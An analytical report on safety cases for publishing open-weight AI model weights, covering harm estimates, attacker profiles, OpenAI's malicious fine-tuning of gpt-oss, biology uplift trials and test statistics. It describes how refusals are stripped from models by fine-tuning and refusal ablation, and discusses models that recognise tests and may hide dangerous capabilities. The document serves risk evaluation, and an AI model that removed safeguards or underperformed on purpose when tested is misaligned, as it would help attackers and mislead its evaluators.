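Developers can get further by splitting an attack into stages. Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has four stages with chances of 50%, 40%, 25% and 20%, for an overall chance of 1%. If the model helps only with the last stage and raises it from 20% to 30%, the overall chance becomes 1.5%. An experiment on that stage alone would need only about 290 attempts with the model and 290 without it. But if the model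 gives the same proportional help with two stages, the overall chance rises to 2.25%, and the added harm rises to $125 million. A developer that tests only one stage therefore needs a reason to believe the model doesn't help with the others.

Anterola and colleagues account for the type of release by multiplying the harm by a single number, which is 1 for a public hosted service and can be higher for open weights. They chose these values as illustrations. A safety case would do better to show separately how publication changes the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, because a reviewer would have little basis for checking a single multiplier.

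### Total harm and added harm

The claim that a model is safe can be absolute, meaning that the model doesn't help enough to matter, or relative, meaning that it adds little to the help people can already get. The same model can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other.

Suppose 1% of the 200 attempts would succeed without any AI, existing models have already raised this to 2%, and the new model would raise it to 2.1%. Attackers using the new model would then do $110 million more damage a year than they would with no AI, but only $10 million more than they would with existing models. With a threshold of $100 million, the new model fails on the absolute reading and passes easily on the relative one.

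A strong argument for the relative reading is that withholding a model does little good if people can cause the same harm without it. The first *International AI Safety Report* found high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. The developer also commits to this reading by using the word "novel" in the claim.

But small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds $10 million a year in damage, all ten pass and yearly damage rises by $100 million. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the total increase can be substantial even if each release looks acceptable.

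Relative claims are also hard to compare. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries usually judge risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, while many AI organisations rely on the difference from a baseline. Their baselines vary, and some organisations use human performance, so two developers can both report a small marginal risk after measuring different things.

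OpenAI made both absolute and relative arguments before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method called malicious fine-tuning. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" level for biological and cyber risk. This is close to an absolute argument, since o3 stands in for a fixed level of capability. For the relative argument, they compared the retrained model with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but didn't substantially advance the frontier.

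A safety case should give both the added harm and the total harm, so that the reviewer can see when the first is small and the second is large. In that case, the developer's argument depends almost entirely on other companies' models.

### Who might misuse the model

The formula needs a separate success rate for each group of attackers, and a developer can't estimate a group's rate without saying who its members are. Zhang proposes describing a threat actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. A full description, called a profile, gives a tier or a range of tiers for every attribute.

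| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it settles for the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for an existing service | Makes breakthroughs in AI methods | Whether they may only write prompts or may also retrain the model and build tools around it |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has complete mastery of the field | Who takes part, and which steps they get help with |
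| Organisational capacity | One person, or up to four people sharing all the work | An institution with 100 or more members | How many people work together, and over how many sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Which software and laboratory equipment they can use |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million | How much they can spend, including on computing |
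| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months | How long they have, including time to learn the set-up |

Zhang based the money tiers on real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million to make sarin. He puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million. If testers failed with $10,000 of computing, that would be weak evidence that a group with millions to spend would also fail.

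The label "moderately capable" could cover both of Zhang's worked profiles, even though they call for different tests. The first is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000, and one to six months. The second is a criminal group of five that has between $50,000 and $1 million and wants to be paid within a week. The graduate already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using participants with real expertise. The criminals know less about their targets, so he suggests testing whether the model fills that gap over several sessions.

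His first profile is also inconsistent. It places the graduate in the technical sophistication tier for people who install and run their own models, but says the graduate has little experience beyond ordinary consumer chatbots. The difference matters for an open-weight release because someone who can run a model only needs to download a modified one, while someone who can't depends on a website that hosts it.

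One group can modify a published model and another can misuse it. Testers should therefore assume an attacker with the technical skill and retraining compute budget of the most capable group likely to share a modified version, but with most of the eventual user's other attributes. For example, a graduate could download a model that someone else spent a million dollars retraining, but that wouldn't give them access to a high-containment laboratory.

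Zhang's six attributes describe people's abilities, but not how many people have those abilities or how many of them want to cause harm. A developer therefore still has to estimate the number of attempts from other evidence.

Developers rarely provide this much detail. Zhang reviewed the frontier safety policies of all 12 developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. In these documents, companies say how they will handle severe risks. Magic gave the fullest description of an attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Minimax had largely published nothing about who might misuse their models.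 Z.AI has since helped Tse and colleagues describe four groups of actors, though without figures for money or time.

These omissions make test results hard to interpret. If one developer measures how much its model helps undergraduates and another measures how much its model helps people with doctorates, nobody can tell from the results which model is more dangerous.

### Kinds of harm

Developers and researchers usually consider the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that people can't stop or correct. Some also track whether a model could automate AI research. The expected-harm formula suits some of these risks better than others.

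Risk is easiest to estimate for cyberattacks, because there are many of them and victims, insurers and police keep records. Biological attacks are so rare that estimates of both the number of attempts and the chance of success are largely guesswork. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical minimum standard for biological risk as well as cyber risk, but found the biological evidence too thin.

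Manipulation is harder to count because one person might use a model to write a million misleading posts, each of which slightly influences a few readers, and it isn't obvious what counts as an "attempt" or a "success". Tse and colleagues add that someone running a private copy of a model can remove the labels that mark its output as AI-generated, which makes a campaign harder to trace.

Loss of control may not involve a malicious person, so threat-actor profiles may not help. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model openly makes the risk worse than releasing it through a hosted service. But "no significant novel harm" compares publishing the model with not publishing it, and a model could be equally dangerous whether it is released openly or through a hosted service. A developer that leaves out loss of control therefore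 needs to show that the model, including modified versions, isn't capable enough for the risk to matter.

### The argument as a tree

With these definitions, the developer can lay out the whole argument:

- Top claim: publishing the weights will add less than the threshold amount of expected harm during the stated period.
  - Scope: the listed harms, actors and pathways include every way the model could add a significant amount of harm.
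    - Evidence: studies of past attacks, and experts who try to think of missing pathways.
  - Added harm: at least one of the following routes works for every listed pathway, and the total across all pathways stays below the threshold.
    - Inability: even the best modified version wouldn't help the listed actors enough to matter.
      - Evidence: tests of modified versions, with the skill, money and time in the profiles.
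    - Small marginal risk: the model would help, but hardly more than what people already have.
      - Evidence: the same tests on existing models and tools, with equal effort.
    - Durable safeguards: the model could have helped, but restoring the dangerous capability would cost more than the listed actors can afford, or more than getting the same help elsewhere.
      - Evidence: serious attempts to remove the safeguards, with the budget of the strongest group likely to share the result.

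The scope claim is easy to overlook and may be the hardest to support. Clymer and colleagues warn that a representative set of harmful requests is difficult to write when there are many routes to harm. Developers can instead test an easier task, such as writing simple malware, because people who can't get help with that probably won't get help with harder tasks. For an open-weight model, it would be better to test a step that many pathways share. If even a modified model can't help with that step, the step blocks every pathway that requires it, including some that nobody has thought of.

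A developer can use different routes for different pathways to harm. The same model might be unable to help with nerve agents, add little to the phishing tools criminals already have, and contain durable safeguards against helping with viruses. The developer still has to add up the harms across all pathways. Fifteen pathways that each add $10 million in harm a year total $150 million, which exceeds a $100 million threshold.

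Clymer and colleagues point out that better societal defences reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. A developer can therefore account for these defences in its estimates of those two quantities, rather than in a separate argument, provided it has evidence that the defences will be in place.

Two routes can also support the same pathway. If the inability argument is wrong, the developer may still be able to show that the marginal risk is small. But the routes often depend on the same tests. Suppose each of three routes has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all three would fail together only once in a thousand cases. If all three depend on one team's ability to retrain the model, they could fail together almost 10% of the time, because a weak team would undermine all of them. The relative argument is somewhat better protected, since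 a weak team may underestimate existing models too. A developer that offers several routes as backups for each other should therefore have different teams test them, using different methods.

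## Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

Inability is the most important of the argument's three routes for open weights, because it doesn't depend on what other companies have released or on safeguards that somebody may learn to remove. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, works through an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template is for AI models in general, but most of it carries over to open weights, provided the testers modify the model before testing it.

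### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues start with the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into claims that a test can support.

The developer first chooses risk scenarios, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model lets this person work as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The developer tests only the easiest scenarios, as a stand-in for the harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that models and people find the same things hard. A model trained on an enormous amount of code might do things an apprentice couldn't, yet fail at tasks the apprentice does every day.

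Testers can't attack a real power station, so the developer turns each scenario into proxy tasks. For cyberattacks these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Finding a weakness and exploiting it take different skills, so the developer tests them separately. The developer also has to show that the tasks are good proxies, either by asking experts or by giving the same tasks to people of known skill.

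The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Testers can let the model work alone, have a person supervise it, or give it to people and measure how much better they do with it. The safety case must explain why the testers' effort was good enough, since a low score is weak evidence of low capability if they used the model badly.

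The developer compares the result with a baseline. A typical lowest-level claim in the argument is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. Goemans and colleagues avoid setting a numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to one.

The last step is the safety margin, the gap between the measured result and the unacceptable level. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of a large set of tasks, and the model solves 25 out of a sample of 100. At 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could be from about 17% to 35%, which is still below the apprentices' rate. Now suppose a better team retrains the model and it solves 35 out of 100. Its true rate could be as high as 45%. The original 15-point margin could cover either sampling error or the better team's improvement, but not both.

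Goemans and colleagues also treat conventional and novel cyberattacks differently, and this part of the template doesn't work once the weights are published. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test for them. Nobody knows what to test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and respond. The developer of an open-weight model can watch and revise but has few ways to respond. Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight. A developer could provide some by testing general abilities that many new attacks would require, such as carrying out a long task without help.

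The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. A score on capture-the-flag challenges wouldn't measure this risk, because the attacker isn't asking the model for help with an attack.

### How much the refusals hide

As Wallace and colleagues note, developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refuses unsafe requests.

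Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much such tests miss. Their toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is free software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They call the difference the safety gap, and measure it with a simple score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but answering them takes knowledge that would also be useful for making weapons. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Ideally, testers would ask dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test and think that publishing one could be a security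 risk.

They tried this on five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. For all but the largest model, they also used refusal ablation, which needs no training. This method finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights so the pattern no longer appears.

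Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and the modified ones answered up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives those two models scores of about 0.03 and 0.04 at 5% compliance, and about 0.52 and 0.81 at 95%. A developer that tested only the released versions would conclude that the large model was hardly more dangerous than the small one. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that the gap between original and modified versions widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

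The method used to remove a model's refusals affects how capable the model remains. Fine-tuned models typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions, whereas refusal ablation left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. A tester who used only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how capable an attacker's model would be.

The scores are rough. A model that guessed at random among four choices and never refused would score 0.25, so a score of 0.52 is less alarming than it looks. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subject, which would make their score too high. The scores could also understate the risk, because the toolkit removes refusals but doesn't teach the model anything new about weapons, and an attacker with money could try to do both.

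### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues used malicious fine-tuning to test what an attacker could make the larger of the two models do in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that modest retraining was unlikely to change this.

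Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give an existing one a lot of extra training. That budget is in line with Zhang's estimate for large-scale malicious fine-tuning.

The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI used the same system it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few attackers are likely to have a better one, which is a good reason for a developer to run this test itself.

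The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while answering questions. The training material included public and in-house question sets, as well as laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They added the protocols because early experiments had shown that the model fell furthest short of experts at spotting such errors. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have.

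They compared the result with o3, using a version of o3 without refusals, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's own biology tests gave these results:

| Test | What the model does | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answers multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
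| ProtocolQA | Finds errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Writes long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explains what went wrong in protocols that aren't online | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

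The released gpt-oss scored about zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert score. The retrained version still scored below the experts on debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the web browser. Much of what made the retrained model more dangerous was therefore already in the released weights.

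SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a computer terminal and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where the model has to string many steps together to complete an attack. Four were easy and one was medium difficulty.

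The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. In the cyber ranges, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time.

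Wallace and colleagues concluded from these results that gpt-oss would add little to what open-weight models already offered. The results also contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers acknowledged the study's limits. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it included no real-world vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. They gave the model only basic tools and didn't try further pre-training, for example on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. They also retrained only gpt-oss and not the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do.

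### How close gpt-oss came to the threshold

OpenAI's absolute argument relied on comparing the retrained model with o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The safety margin is therefore the distance from the retrained model to o3 plus the distance from o3 to the threshold.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss model looks close to o3. It beat o3 by a point on one of OpenAI's tests and roughly matched it on SecureBio's. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes o3 as close to the "High" threshold. In earlier tests, o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the assessment depended heavily on how well testers could train gpt-oss to find errors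 in protocols.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with deliberate errors. Another was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the recommendations, while METR counts eight as implemented and an urgent one as only partly addressed.

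METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds are or how it arrived at them. Without them, a reviewer can't work out how much room the study left for mistakes. OpenAI's use of only basic tools wouldn't matter much if the retrained model was far below the threshold, but if it was just below, a slightly better attempt might have changed the conclusion.

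METR was also limited to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the ones in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

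### Why a low score can mislead

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and what a better attempt could have got.

Fine-tuning is one of the best tools for closing the gap between the abilities a model shows in tests and those an attacker could bring out. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* recommends adversarial fine-tuning to distinguish abilities a model lacks from those it suppresses. If brief training makes a model good at something, the model probably had most of the ability already. But the company also lists as an open question how far safeguards degrade as an attacker puts in more time, data and effort.

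Testers may stop training too soon. A developer should publish the model's score at several points during the training, along with what the training cost. If the score stayed flat for the second half of the budget, that is fairly good evidence that more of the same training wouldn't raise it. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the worst case is higher than the test measured.

Using more computing power when running a model can also raise its scores. METR asked OpenAI to show how much, so Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer a biology question and took the most common answer, which made no difference. In cybersecurity, they tried training the model on another model's successful attempts and having it choose the best of several next moves. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. These results strengthen the case for gpt-oss, but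 they cover only the methods one team thought to try.

Weak tools are a more serious problem for the cyber results. Most of the failures the researchers saw had little to do with hacking. The model mismanaged its time, had trouble with its tools, made poor use of hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Better software around the model might prevent some of these mistakes, for example by recording what the model has tried and sending it back to an unfinished idea. Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which such software improved results, but didn't build it themselves. The model's low cyber scores are therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who is good at building tools than about one who only retrains the model.

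A model may also do worse because it detects that it is being tested. Earlier work had found that a single model with 70 billion weights internally distinguishes tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) examined how this ability changes with a model's size. They warn that models may conceal dangerous capabilities during testing. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily fail it deliberately, but a safety case that depends on low scores has to address the possibility.

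Malicious fine-tuning partly deals with the problem of a model holding back during testing. If the model holds back on only some attempts, reinforcement learning will reward the successes and make them more common. If it never makes a real attempt, there is nothing to reward. Testers can then train it on worked examples of success instead, and compare its scores on tasks that are obviously tests with its scores on tasks that look like ordinary work.

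A team's success on other tests can show that its methods work. OpenAI's team raised the Gryphon score from about zero to above the experts' score, so it could recover knowledge that refusals had hidden. That is much weaker evidence that the team could bring out the model's full ability in a long cyberattack. A developer could test this by using the same methods on a model that is known to be good at long attacks but performs badly with basic tools. If the methods don't bring out that known ability, their failure with the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

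### What zero successes can prove

Even with perfect elicitation, a tester can only make so many attempts. Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At 95% confidence, the highest value of p that a tester can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

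For 30 attempts, p is 9.5%, which means that a model with a 9.5% success rate would still fail all 30 attempts 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
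| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 9.5% would be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success would be 63% in 10 attempts and 95% in 30. Small rates also matter when each success does a lot of damage. In the earlier example of attacks on large companies, raising the success rate by half a percentage point added $50 million a year in damage. Thirty simulated attacks without a success couldn't rule out a rate of 9.5%, which is nearly twenty times that increase.

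How often an attacker can retry depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges at least once. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private machine. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live network, however, would probably attract attention. A safety case should therefore give the chance of success both for a single attempt and over as many attempts as the attacker could realistically make.

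The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. A model that fails a task because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail it a hundred times for the same reason, so the hundred attempts are good evidence only about that task. OpenAI used five cyber ranges, so a reviewer who wants to know how gpt-oss would do on other networks effectively has five trials. If the five were a random sample of similar networks, failing all of them would still be consistent with a model that could complete 45% of such networks.

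That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Four of the five ranges were easy, and real company networks are more complex, so a model that can't complete the easy ranges is unlikely to do well on a real network. Goemans and colleagues test the easiest scenarios first for this reason. A zero on an easy task is much more informative than a zero on a hard one, provided the testers made a serious attempt.

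When every model scores zero, a test also can't show how close any of them is to succeeding. Both o3 and gpt-oss scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints, though o3 did better on the other challenges. Testers can get more information by recording how many steps a model completes or how many hints it needs. A model that completes nine of ten steps leaves a much smaller safety margin than one that fails at the first, even though both score zero.

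These bounds apply only to the version of the model that the testers built, with the tools they gave it, and don't account for a better attacker. If someone else's version has twice the chance of success, 30 failures by the testers' version are consistent with a 19% success rate for the other version. Running more attempts reduces the statistical uncertainty but doesn't reduce the elicitation gap.

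### Who runs worst-case tests

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their study as a guide, but few seem to have done so. As of their March 2026 review of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice suits closed models and misses risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

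Earlier releases had similar omissions. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what leading open-weight developers had published. They found that Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short safety evaluation, apparently of the model with its refusals intact. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but outsiders can't use those to judge a release.

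There are some signs of change in 2026. Thinking Machines lists adversarial fine-tuning among the tests of its Inkling model. Z.AI, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step.

Outsiders can do some of this work too. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests for models after tampering, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. Using several methods makes it less likely that a model passes only because the tester picked the wrong one. Smaller teams can't always test the largest models, though. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their software to remove the refusals from the 405-billion-weight Llama on their eight high-end chips, so they had to write a separate program for a compressed version.

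Outside tests also tend to come too late to affect a release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October 2026 on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI had already published. Mozilla had published security fixes for its Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

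## From test scores to harm in the world

A test score records how well a model did on a set of tasks. Harm also depends on who uses the model and the obstacles they face, so a developer needs further premises to draw conclusions about harm from a score.

If the score is low, the developer wants to conclude that the model won't help anyone cause serious harm. That follows only if the real task is at least as hard as the tested one, and if an attacker couldn't get more out of the model than the testers did. If the score is high, the developer can still argue that the release is safe, but has to show that something other than ignorance will stop people, such as being unable to carry out the instructions or get the materials. Testing the model alone provides no evidence of this.

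The most capable models now score high on biology tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to a post for METR (2026) by a senior author of the largest laboratory trial so far, companies used to rule out danger by citing tests on which models did worse than experts, but most of those tests no longer serve that purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. A developer that publishes weights can't count on most such safeguards, so it needs evidence of what people could do with the model's help.

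### From knowledge to laboratory work

A biological attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, prepare it, release it and avoid being stopped. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence to score attack plans stage by stage. A chatbot can supply information for every stage, but several stages also require tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

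Researchers disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tested Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience, counts uplift as real only when it makes a beginner competent at the practical work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to use a pipette in days with supervision or weeks without, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

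Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without separate safety filters.

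The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were to keep human cells alive, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Nobody gave the participants written procedures or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

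| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as the trial's planners assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture alone, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the core sequence. They seem to have helped with cell culture, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

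So few people finished that the researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have somewhat lowered people's chance of success or more than doubled it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.3.

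These results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Most participants learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even with a free laboratory and unlimited attempts. A real attacker would also have to find the equipment and materials, a step the trial left out.

### Why the trial can't settle a release now

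The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. If the models really had raised completion by a factor of about 1.4, from 6.6% to 9.3%, confirming it by the usual statistical standards would have taken roughly 1,500 people in each group.

The models are also old. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that some of the participants' failures had little to do with manual skill. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list and a suitable method for joining them, which is purely a thinking task.

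The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 produced the correct DNA, practical skill had looked like the main obstacle. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right fragments and the right method, which puts the success rate among them at 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory.

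Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A safety case that cites the 2025 trial as proof that novices lack the necessary hands-on skills therefore relies partly on errors that newer models no longer make.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants used general chatbots, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for help. An attacker could download an open-weight model retrained for laboratory work and connected to better tools. The trial also tested novices, not people with some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

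### Newer evidence on uplift

Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice questions, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

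The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices were evidently failing to get the best answers out of the models, or to recognise good answers. This matters for a release because newer systems leave less for the novice to do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running some biological design work.

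AI agents may also come to do physical laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and fixed some breakdowns, and the experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner points out that this does not show a novice could do dangerous work there. But AutoDNA weakens a safety argument that depends on users lacking practical skill, at least for users with access to such a laboratory.

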